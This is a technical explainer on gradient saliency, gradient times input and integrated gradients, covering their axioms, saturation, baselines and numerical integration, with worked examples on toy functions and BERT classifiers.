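# Gradient saliency and integrated gradients: their axioms, their failures and their behaviour on transformer models

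## What an attribution is and what it is asked to explain

Gradient saliency, gradient times input and integrated gradients (IG) are methods for scoring how much each part of an input contributed to a neural network's output. They score the pixels of a photograph, or the words or pieces of words in a sentence. Researchers call the list of scores an attribution. All three methods use the gradient, a set of slopes that any software for training networks can already compute, so they work on an existing network without changing it. They often give quite different scores for the same prediction, and researchers disagree about which to trust, and for what.

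### A classifier, its gradient and its two outputs

A classifier is a function that takes numbers as input and returns a score for each class. A simple one might sort film reviews into positive and negative. Its input has one entry for each word in a dictionary, which is 1 if the word occurs in the review and 0 if it doesn't. Each word has a weight, and the classifier adds up the weights of the words present, plus a constant. For the review "a warm and funny film", let the weights be 1.2 for "warm", 1.6 for "funny", 0.1 for "film" and zero for the other two words, with a constant of 0.1. The total, called the logit, is 3.0. The sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns a logit $z$ into a probability, here 0.95 that the review is positive. With several classes, the softmax function computes each class's probability by dividing the exponential of its logit by the sum of the exponentials for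 all classes.

The gradient gives, for each input number, the rate at which the output changes when that number increases slightly and the others stay fixed. In the toy classifier, the slope of the logit with respect to a word is the word's weight. A neural network has no fixed weight for each word. The effect of "funny" depends on whether "not" comes before it, so the slopes change from one input to the next. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all the slopes at a given input in one backward pass.

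For the toy classifier the attribution is easy: 1.2 for "warm", 1.6 for "funny", 0.1 for "film" and 0 for the other words. The scores sum to 2.9, which is the difference between the review's logit of 3.0 and the 0.1 that an empty review would get. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) generalises this to a network $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, as the empty review does here. An attribution is then a vector $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction $F(x)$.

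That definition leaves "contribution" largely undefined for a real network. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that infinitely many lists of scores add up to the right total, because there is only one prediction and many unknown scores. It adds that importance has no rigorous mathematical definition. A list with one number per word also cannot represent interactions. If "not" and "funny" make a review negative only in combination, a method has to divide the joint effect between them, and the list does not show that it did.

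Anyone computing an attribution must also choose whether to explain the logit or the probability. In the toy classifier, deleting "funny" lowers the probability by 0.15 and deleting "warm" lowers it by 0.09, but deleting both lowers it by 0.40. On the logit, the two effects add up. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) recommends the logit for a related reason. A probability can never change by more than 1, so when strong words favour the same class, their attributions must sum to a small total, and each word looks weaker than it would alone. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) reports the opposing argument that only the probability reflects how one class stands relative to the others. A word that raises every class's logit by the same amount leaves the prediction unchanged, yet an attribution of a single logit would give that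 word credit.

In a two-class model with a single logit, the choice between explaining the logit and explaining the probability matters less. The gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the logit times $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.045 in the example and is the same for every word. A method that uses the gradient at one point therefore ranks the words identically either way. IG averages gradients from many points, where this factor differs, so its ranking can change.

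### How text enters a transformer

Much of the evidence on text comes from transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. The most important transformer here is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google. It is a bidirectional encoder, so its representation of each word can depend on the words on both sides. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) still describe it as the most widely used model of its kind in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*.

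BERT first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It looks up a vector for each token, called the token embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position and a third that marks which of two input sentences it belongs to. There is nothing halfway between the words "warm" and "dull", so a slope with respect to a word has no meaning. Gradient methods instead take slopes with respect to the numbers in the word's embedding. In BERT-base, the smaller version of the model, each token has 768 such numbers and therefore 768 slopes, which must be reduced to one score. One option is the gradient norm, which is the length of the vector of slopes. Another is gradient times input, which is the dot product of the slopes with the embedding.

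Attention then lets the tokens exchange information. From each token's vector the network computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors too. The attention score between token $i$ and token $j$ is the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key, divided by the square root of the key's dimension $d_k$. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1, and token $i$ receives the values of all tokens in those proportions:

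$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Vaswani and colleagues included the division because they suspected that large scores push the softmax into regions where its gradient is extremely small. BERT-base has 12 layers, each with 12 of these attention heads. After the attention step in every layer, a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately.

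Each of the two steps has a residual connection, which adds the step's input to its output: $y = F(x) + x$. The design comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), a computer vision paper. The slope of $y$ with respect to $x$ is the slope of $F$ plus one, so the gradient can still pass directly back to the step's input where $F$ is flat.

Layer normalisation follows each addition. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, devised it to make training faster and more stable. In a transformer it takes the vector $x$ of one token, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the numbers in it and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies a gain $g$ and a bias $b$ whose values come from training:

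$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + b$$

Doubling every number in $x$ also doubles $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the result stays the same. The step discards the overall size of a token's vector.

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT in two stages. In pretraining, BERT learned to predict a random 15 per cent of the tokens in a corpus of books and English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words in total. A mask token replaced most of the tokens to be predicted. Fine-tuning turns the pretrained network into a classifier. Every input begins with a classification token, whose final vector feeds one new layer that produces a logit for each class. Training on labelled examples then adjusts all the weights. After fine-tuning, BERT-base reached 93.5 per cent accuracy on SST2, a collection of short film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

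### What people want from an attribution

The main use of attributions is debugging. A classifier can do well on a test set by relying on a cue that happens to accompany the label in its data. Filippova and Ebert (2022), in a blog post also titled *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, describe film-review classifiers that predict a positive label whenever they see "7 out of 10", even if the rest of the review is rewritten to be negative. They also mention toxicity detectors that treat words for social groups as signs of abuse. Bastings and colleagues write that heat maps over medical images helped uncover classifiers that had learned to rely on marks and tags left by doctors. Developers have since applied the same methods to large language models. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool built at Google that adds up token scores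 over the words, sentences or paragraphs of a long prompt, so that the prompt's writer can find the passage that most influenced the output.

Other people want attributions to justify a decision. Sundararajan and colleagues imagine a network that diagnoses a condition from a scan and shows the doctor which part of the image led to the recommendation. They also suggest using attributions to find rules that a simpler, hand-written system could apply.

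An attribution used for debugging or justification has to be right about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A heat map that highlights "warm" and "funny" will satisfy most readers whether or not the network used those words. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

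Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, since anyone who could tell by eye whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful. Their example is a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and so make better decisions, although the highlights do not reflect how the model works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people reach their goals, as a third property to measure separately.

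Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will always fail to match the model on some input. They ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. That question is more useful for gradient methods, because how well they perform depends heavily on the model.

### Early history

Before 2010, most techniques for finding relevant features described a whole dataset at once, with decision trees the main exception. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed explaining a single prediction by the gradient of the class probability at that input. The sign of each entry shows whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows how strongly. They had drug discovery in mind, where chemists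 must decide how to modify a compound. Their explanations agreed with what chemists knew about toxic groups of atoms.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to deep image classifiers. They took the gradient of the class's logit and scored each pixel by the largest absolute value among its colour channels. Shrikumar and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the input, which approximates how the output would change if the input went to zero, and found the resulting maps much better. However, they argued for their own method, DeepLIFT, because a gradient can be zero at an input that matters, a problem called saturation. For text, Bastings and colleagues trace the dot product of gradient and embedding to Denil and others (2015). Sundararajan and colleagues addressed saturation with IG, which averages the gradient along a straight line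 from the baseline to the input. They defended it with axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish faults in the attribution method from faults in the model.

### One word, three verdicts

Bastings and colleagues test attribution methods on cues planted in the training data. Their study opens with a BERT classifier and a film review from SST2 that contains the token "eastwood". Gradient norm ranks "eastwood" as the most important token in the sentence, gradient times input gives it the lowest score, and IG places it somewhere in the middle.

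The three can disagree without any miscalculation. The gradient's norm is never negative, while the dot product of a gradient $g$ and an embedding $e$ equals $\lVert g \rVert \lVert e \rVert \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. If the gradient is long and points away from the embedding, the same token can rank first by the norm and last by the dot product. IG uses gradients at other points. But a developer who suspected the classifier of tying particular names to the label would still not know, as Bastings and colleagues remark, whether this review supports or contradicts that suspicion.

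## The gradient, gradient times input and saturation

In a linear model, multiplying each feature's value by its weight gives that feature's exact contribution to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use the example of an investor whose capital after ten years is $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts in two investments. If $x_1$ is 100,000 dollars and $x_2$ is 1,000 dollars, the investor ends up with 115,000 dollars, of which 105,000 came from $x_1$ and 10,000 from $x_2$. The weights rank the investments in the opposite order because they measure how much each additional dollar would add to the final capital.

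In a neural network, the gradient at an input $x$ can stand in for the weights. Taylor's first-order approximation uses the slopes at $x$ to estimate the output at another point $x'$:

$$f(x') \approx f(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x'_i - x_i)$$

Setting $x'$ to zero and rearranging gives

$$f(x) - f(0) \approx \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Each term on the right is a gradient times input score, and Shrikumar and colleagues had this approximation in mind when they proposed the method. The approximation is exact for a linear model but can be badly wrong for a network, because the slopes at $x$ may be very different from the slopes between $x$ and zero.

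### What each score measures

Gradient saliency measures how the output would respond to a small change in the input. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish this from explaining the prediction, using the example of a network that detects cars. The gradient addresses "what makes this image more/less a car?", while an explanation of the prediction should address "what makes this image a car?" In the version of saliency they describe, each pixel's score is its squared derivative, so the scores sum to the squared length of the gradient, which has no fixed relation to the output. Small-change scores are useful for finding adversarial perturbations, which are tiny alterations that make a classifier fail. Ancona and colleagues argue that people who want an explanation usually want to know how much a feature's presence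 added to the output.

Taking absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues did, also discards the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. This can make sense for images. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a ball classifier may have positive gradients for a white ball on a dark background and negative ones for a dark ball on a bright background. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ordinary photographs, but that signs were informative for handwritten digits, which are always white.

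Gradient times input keeps the sign but measures everything from zero, whether or not zero is a sensible reference. If black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background always gets a score of zero, even when the classifier detects it. For a token, zero is an embedding of all zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word. Smilkov and colleagues add that multiplying by the image makes a map look sharper, and some of that sharpness may come from edges in the photograph that the gradient didn't pick out.

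### When the scores sum to the output

Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions gives the total of the gradient times input scores for a large class of functions. A function is homogeneous of degree $k$ if multiplying every input by a positive number $t$ multiplies the output by $t^k$, so that $f(tx) = t^k f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and then setting $t = 1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = k f(x)$$

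When the degree is 1, the scores sum exactly to the output. A network has degree 1 if it has no biases (the constants that each unit adds to its weighted sum) and its only nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Doubling the input of such a network doubles the value of every unit. Take $f = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$. The output is $8 - 2 = 6$ and the slopes are 1 and 3, so each input scores 3. The scores sum to the output even though the function isn't linear. This contradicts the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), which states that gradient times input is complete only for linear functions.

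For a function that is homogeneous of degree 2, the gradient times input scores sum to twice the output. For example, when $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 4$, the product $x_1 x_2$ is 12 and its partial derivatives are 4 and 3, so each input scores 12 and the total is 24. Each score is reasonable by itself, since setting either input to zero reduces the output to zero, but the total counts the same 12 twice. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so double counting can arise in transformers too.

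If a function is homogeneous of degree 0, rescaling the input leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient-times-input scores sum to zero however large the output is. For example, the share $x_1/(x_1 + x_2)$ is 0.75 at $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$. Its slopes there are 1/16 and −3/16, so the scores are 3/16 and −3/16. Layer normalisation is also homogeneous of degree 0 before it adds its bias.

Most networks do have biases, and these take up part of the output. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) splits a logit of a ReLU network into a homogeneous part and a remainder:

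$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}$$

The remainder can be large. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, consider the unit $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$. At $x = 9.9$, the output and gradient times input are both 0. At $x = 10.1$, the output is 0.1, but gradient times input assigns 10.1 to $x$ and −10 to the bias. They saw a similar jump in a network trained on simulated DNA. Scores rose suddenly once a stretch of DNA matched a protein's binding pattern well enough, and then differed little between good matches and better ones.

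In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) proved that for any function of degree $k \geq 1$, IG with a baseline of zero equals gradient times input divided by $k$. The two methods should therefore agree on networks of degree 1. The researchers built such networks by removing the biases from three image classifiers, trained them on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, and compared them with the ordinary versions. The two methods agreed on the networks without biases.

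| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without biases | Gap to IG with biases | Gap to IG without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The gap is the mean absolute relative difference between gradient times input and IG. The gap that remains without biases comes from approximating IG's integral numerically. Removing the biases lowered accuracy by at most 1.44 percentage points.

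Hesse and colleagues also blurred pixels progressively, from the lowest-scoring up, and measured how high the logit of the correct class stayed. On AlexNet without biases, IG scored 7.38 using 128 gradient computations, and gradient times input scored the same using one. The gradient alone scored 3.87, hardly better than the 3.81 for random scores. This is unsurprising, because the gradient must be multiplied by the pixel's value before its sign shows whether the pixel raised the logit. But on one of their other three measures, the gradient alone did slightly better than IG.

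A network without biases always outputs zero for a zero input. Hesse and colleagues recommend checking the effect of this restriction before adopting the design. Removing biases alone doesn't give every architecture degree 1, because the other operations must also scale with their inputs. ReLU and max pooling do, but attention and layer normalisation don't.

### Equivalences with propagation methods

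Some attribution methods look unrelated to the gradient because they pass credit backwards through the network by their own rules. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output and divides each unit's share of the credit among its inputs in proportion to weight times value. The ε-LRP variant uses a small constant to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each unit's value with its value on a reference input.

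Ancona and colleagues proved that ordinary backpropagation produces both sets of scores after one substitution. Wherever backpropagation uses the derivative of an activation function $\phi$ at $z$, ε-LRP uses the ratio $\phi(z)/z$, and the result is then multiplied by the input. For ReLU that ratio is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative, exactly like the derivative. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, ε-LRP is therefore the same as gradient times input. DeepLIFT, in its "Rescale" version, uses

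$$\frac{\phi(z) - \phi(\bar z)}{z - \bar z}$$

where $\bar z$ is the unit's value on the reference input, and multiplies by the difference between input and reference. With a reference of zero and no biases, $\bar z$ is zero everywhere and the ratio becomes that of ε-LRP.

Together with the result of Hesse and colleagues, this means that on a ReLU network without biases, gradient times input and ε-LRP give the same scores as DeepLIFT and IG with a zero reference. The agreement between these methods on such a network therefore does not independently confirm that the scores are right.

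The methods can give different scores on other networks. The sigmoid is 0.5 at zero, so its ratio $\phi(z)/z$ becomes extremely large near zero, and Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP then concentrates the scores on a few features. In recurrent networks whose gates multiply one signal by another, DeepLIFT's scores may not sum to the change in output. However, all the methods Ancona and colleagues tested agreed on a very shallow classifier of film reviews, because the network behaved almost linearly and each word contributed independently of its context.

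### Saturation

The most important failure of gradient times input occurs when the output has stopped changing with the input. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$ and is constant afterwards. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and $x$ must be responsible for the whole change because it is the only input. But the slope at $x = 2$ is 0, so gradient saliency and gradient times input both give $x$ a score of 0. IG avoids this by multiplying the change in $x$, which is 2, by the average slope between 0 and 2, which is one half, to give $x$ a score of 1.

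Deleting features one at a time doesn't necessarily reveal saturation. In the DeepLIFT paper, Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network whose output stops changing once two inputs sum to more than 1. When both inputs are 1, both gradients are zero, and setting either input to zero doesn't change the output. The same could happen when a sentiment classifier reads a review with two enthusiastic words, either of which is enough for a positive prediction.

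Saturation also occurs in trained networks. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) gradually brightened thirty random ImageNet photographs from black to full brightness and recorded the output of Google's Inception classifier. The probability of the top class levelled off before full brightness for every photograph, and at about a fifth of full brightness for most.

They also examined a photograph that the network labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When they blacked out parts of those areas, the probability rose to 0.9966, so the network evidently didn't need those pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that gradients flatten late in training, after the network has learned a feature well enough to place the input far from the boundary between classes. If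 so, the features a network has learned best are most at risk of getting low gradient scores.

How often saturation matters depends on the task. Shrikumar and colleagues used attributions to choose which pixels to erase when turning one handwritten digit into another. IG did about as well as gradient times input, which they took as a sign that saturation was uncommon in that network.

### Logits, probabilities and saturation

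Some saturation comes only from the last step, which turns logits into probabilities. Suppose two words each add 5 to the logit of a two-class model with no bias term. The logit is 10 and the probability is 0.99995, up from 0.5 with neither word. The slope of the sigmoid at 10 is about 0.000045, so gradient times input on the probability gives each word about 0.0002. On the logit it gives each word 5, exactly the amount the word added. Someone comparing the probability-based scores across reviews would wrongly conclude that words matter least in the reviews the model is surest about.

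Switching to logits doesn't help when the flat region lies deeper in the network. In the Inception experiment, the logits and the values in intermediate layers also levelled off.

With several classes, logits have a drawback of their own. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, write out the gradient of the softmax probability $p_c$ in terms of the logits $z_i$. Rearranged, it is

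$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_i p_i \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}\right)$$

The bracket subtracts the average slope of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities, from the slope of one class's logit. When $p_c$ is close to 1, that average is almost the same as the slope of $z_c$ and the gradient vanishes. The gradient of a single logit involves no such subtraction, and *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that it can therefore be changed arbitrarily without affecting the model's predictions. Adding 100 times the value of one background pixel to every logit would give that pixel an enormous gradient but leave every prediction the same. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't discourage such additions.

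Lerma and Lucas recommend logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients, and probabilities for methods such as IG that average over a path. They support this mainly with mathematical arguments and show a few example maps. As a compromise for DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues suggest computing each feature's score for every class's logit, then subtracting the mean over classes. This works equally well for gradient times input. The subtraction cancels anything added to all the logits, and a saturated softmax can't shrink the resulting scores. A model with a single logit and a sigmoid doesn't need the correction, because its probability determines its logit.

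### Unstable gradients and SmoothGrad

Gradients can also fail by changing too fast. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied ReLU networks with random weights, one input and one output. They computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Neighbouring inputs had similar slopes in a network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the slopes looked like white noise.

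This happens because each ReLU is either on or off, and the gradient sums over the paths through the network whose units are all on. For a typical pair of inputs, half the units in a layer are on for each input, but only a quarter are on for both. Each extra layer therefore halves the proportion of paths that the two gradients share, and after $L$ layers their correlation is $1/2^L$, which for 24 layers is less than one ten-millionth. In networks with residual connections and batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's values over a batch of examples, the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$.

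These results apply to networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. They don't directly cover BERT, which has residual connections but uses layer normalisation. However, Smilkov and colleagues found large fluctuations in a trained Inception network. As they added increasing amounts of imperceptible noise to one photograph, the derivatives for a single pixel changed substantially, although the network classified every version correctly.

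Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Smilkov and colleagues found that a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked well, and that averaging over more than 50 noisy copies changed the maps little. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps consistently looked more coherent than those of the plain gradient or IG, but a judgement by eye can't establish faithfulness. They also acknowledge that scattered pixels might really matter to the network, and that SmoothGrad might sharpen maps for some reason other than the one they propose.

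With enough copies, the average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output is the network's output averaged over the same noise. Sarpong and Commey point out that this holds only if the gradients are averaged with their signs. Averaging absolute values gives a map that isn't the gradient of any smoothed model.

SmoothGrad handles sudden jumps in the gradient better than it handles saturation. For the unit $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$, the smoothed slope climbs gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping at 10. But at $x = 10$ the smoothed slope is 0.5, so multiplying by the input still gives a score of 5 when the unit's output is 0. For the saturated function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the slope at a noisy copy of the input is non-zero only if the noise moves it below 1. With $\sigma = 0.4$, which is 20 per cent of the range from 0 to 2, this happens to about 0.6 per cent of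 copies. The smoothed gradient is then about 0.006, and multiplying by the input gives 0.012, although the output rises by 1 over that range.

More noise would sample points further from the original input, but it also produces inputs the network was never meant to handle. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.6 per cent of the noise left in SmoothGrad's maps to copies with pixel values outside the valid range. The problem is more basic in a text classifier, because adding random noise to a token's embedding almost never gives the embedding of another token.

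## Integrated gradients: formula, baseline and path

SmoothGrad samples gradients close to the input, so in a saturated network most of its samples can land where the output is flat. Integrated gradients samples them along a straight line from the baseline to the input, which includes the stretch where the output was still changing. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of feature $i$ as

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

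The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline $x'$ to 1 at the input $x$. With a black baseline, the network receives the photograph at 30 per cent of its brightness when $\alpha = 0.3$. The integral is the average slope of the output with respect to pixel $i$ over all the copies from black to full brightness. The factor in front is the difference between the pixel's input value and its baseline value. Multiplying the slope by this difference gives a change in output, so the scores are in the same units as the output.

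For text, the formula gives one score for each number in a token's embedding. The token's score is normally the sum of these.

### Computing the integral

The saturated function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ is simple enough to integrate by hand. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the point at $\alpha$ is $2\alpha$. The slope there is 1 as long as $2\alpha$ is below 1, and 0 afterwards, so

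$$\text{IG} = 2\left(\int_0^{1/2} 1\,d\alpha + \int_{1/2}^1 0\,d\alpha\right) = 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$$

For a real network, software has to estimate the integral from a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the path into $m$ equal steps and use the gradient at the far end of each one:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

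With ten steps, the points for the example are 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2.0. The slope is 1 at the first four points. The function bends at the fifth, 1.0, so it has no slope there, and standard software returns 0. The estimate is therefore $2 \times 4/10 = 0.8$. Using the midpoint of each step instead gives the points 0.1, 0.3 and so on up to 1.9. Five of them have a slope of 1, so the estimate is exactly 1.0. But a midpoint can also land on the bend, as one does with eleven steps, where the estimate is 0.91.

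IG's scores should sum to the change in output between baseline and input. Here the output rises from 0 to 1, so the estimate of 0.8 is too low. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the sum every time and adding steps if the gap is large. They found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually bring the sum within 5 per cent, though a translation system with a highly nonlinear output needed 100 to 1,000. In the example, the far-end rule first comes within 5 per cent at 21 steps, where the estimate is 0.952.

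The check covers only the total, so it can miss errors that cancel. Take $F(x_1, x_2) = f(x_1) - f(x_2)$ with both inputs at 2 and a baseline of zero. The correct scores are 1 and −1. Ten steps with the far-end rule give 0.8 and −0.8, each a fifth too small in magnitude. The check still passes because the scores sum to zero, which matches the change in output.

A more accurate integral doesn't necessarily give a more useful attribution. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, explained a BERT classifier's predictions on SST2 with 50 steps and then with 250. The average gap between the sum of scores and the change in output fell from 0.304 to 0.055. Comprehensiveness, measured here as the drop in the predicted class's probability when the top-scored fifth of the words is removed, rose only from 0.345 to 0.352.

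### Why the scores sum to the change in output

The proof takes two steps. Along the straight line, the output depends on the single number $\alpha$, and the chain rule gives its rate of change:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $F(x) - F(x')$ on the left, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the sum of the IG scores on the right. The slope of a ReLU network jumps at its bends, but a line normally crosses these at isolated points, which don't affect the integral. The equality between the summed scores and $F(x) - F(x')$ is called completeness, and is one of the axioms Sundararajan and colleagues used to justify IG.

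The same proof works for a curved path. Let $\gamma(t)$ be any smooth path with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$, and score each feature by

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma'_i(t)\,dt$$

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that these scores also sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, by the fundamental theorem for line integrals. However, the individual scores depend on the path. For example, if $F = x_1 x_2$, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), the straight line gives each feature a score of 0.5. A path that first raises $x_1$ to 1 and then raises $x_2$ gives $x_1$ a score of 0, because the slope along $x_1$ is zero while $x_2$ is zero, and gives $x_2$ a score of 1. Both pairs of scores have the correct sum, so a user of IG can't test the choice of path by checking the sum, and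 the same is true of the baseline.

### Baselines for images

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline for which the output is close to zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the output itself. They also want the baseline to contain no signal, so they use a black image. Without this second requirement, someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until the network gave "elephant" a score of zero, then use it as the baseline for an elephant photograph. Features of the microscope would then be mixed into the attribution.

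The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for any feature that equals its baseline value. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore score zero, as they do with gradient times input. Zero is the right score for an absent feature, but a black pixel can also be part of an object. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a blackbird, whose black pixels score zero even if the network recognises the bird by its colour.

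Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, describe the same problem in medical data. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, and a model might correctly predict a high risk because of it, but IG with an all-zero baseline would attribute none of that prediction to blood sugar. They compare several alternative baselines for images, and each has weaknesses.

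| Baseline | Pixels that tend to score low regardless of the network | Other drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black ones | |
| White | White ones | |
| Blurred copy of the image | Those similar to their neighbours | Favours edges and fine texture |
| Valid image farthest from the input | None | Still contains much information about the input |
| One image of random noise | Those the noise happens to match | Scores depend on the draw |
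| Random noise added to the input | Those the noise barely changes | With little noise, the baseline still shows the object |

In a linear model, averaging the scores over several baselines moves these blind spots but does not remove them. If feature $i$ has weight $w_i$, its score for one baseline is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, so its average score is $w_i$ times the difference between $x_i$ and the average baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues mention a TensorFlow tutorial that averages the results for black and white baselines. In a linear model, this gives the same scores as a single grey baseline, so mid-grey pixels score zero. In a real network, the slopes differ between the two paths, so grey pixels usually get a nonzero score.

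Expected gradients, a method by Erion and others (2021), draws its baselines from the training data. Sturmfels and colleagues write it as

$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\right]$$

where $D$ is the collection of training images. Each sample uses a new training image and a new random point on the line from it to the input. The scores sum to the output for $x$ minus the average output over the training images. With the same number of samples, the sum converges more slowly than IG's, because the estimate has to average over baselines as well as over points on a path.

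Changing the baseline also changes what the scores explain. With a black baseline, the scores divide up the difference between the network's output for this photograph and its output for a black image. Expected gradients instead compares the photograph with a typical one, so a feature that most training images share will get little credit even if the network depends on it. Two attributions can therefore disagree even when both are calculated correctly.

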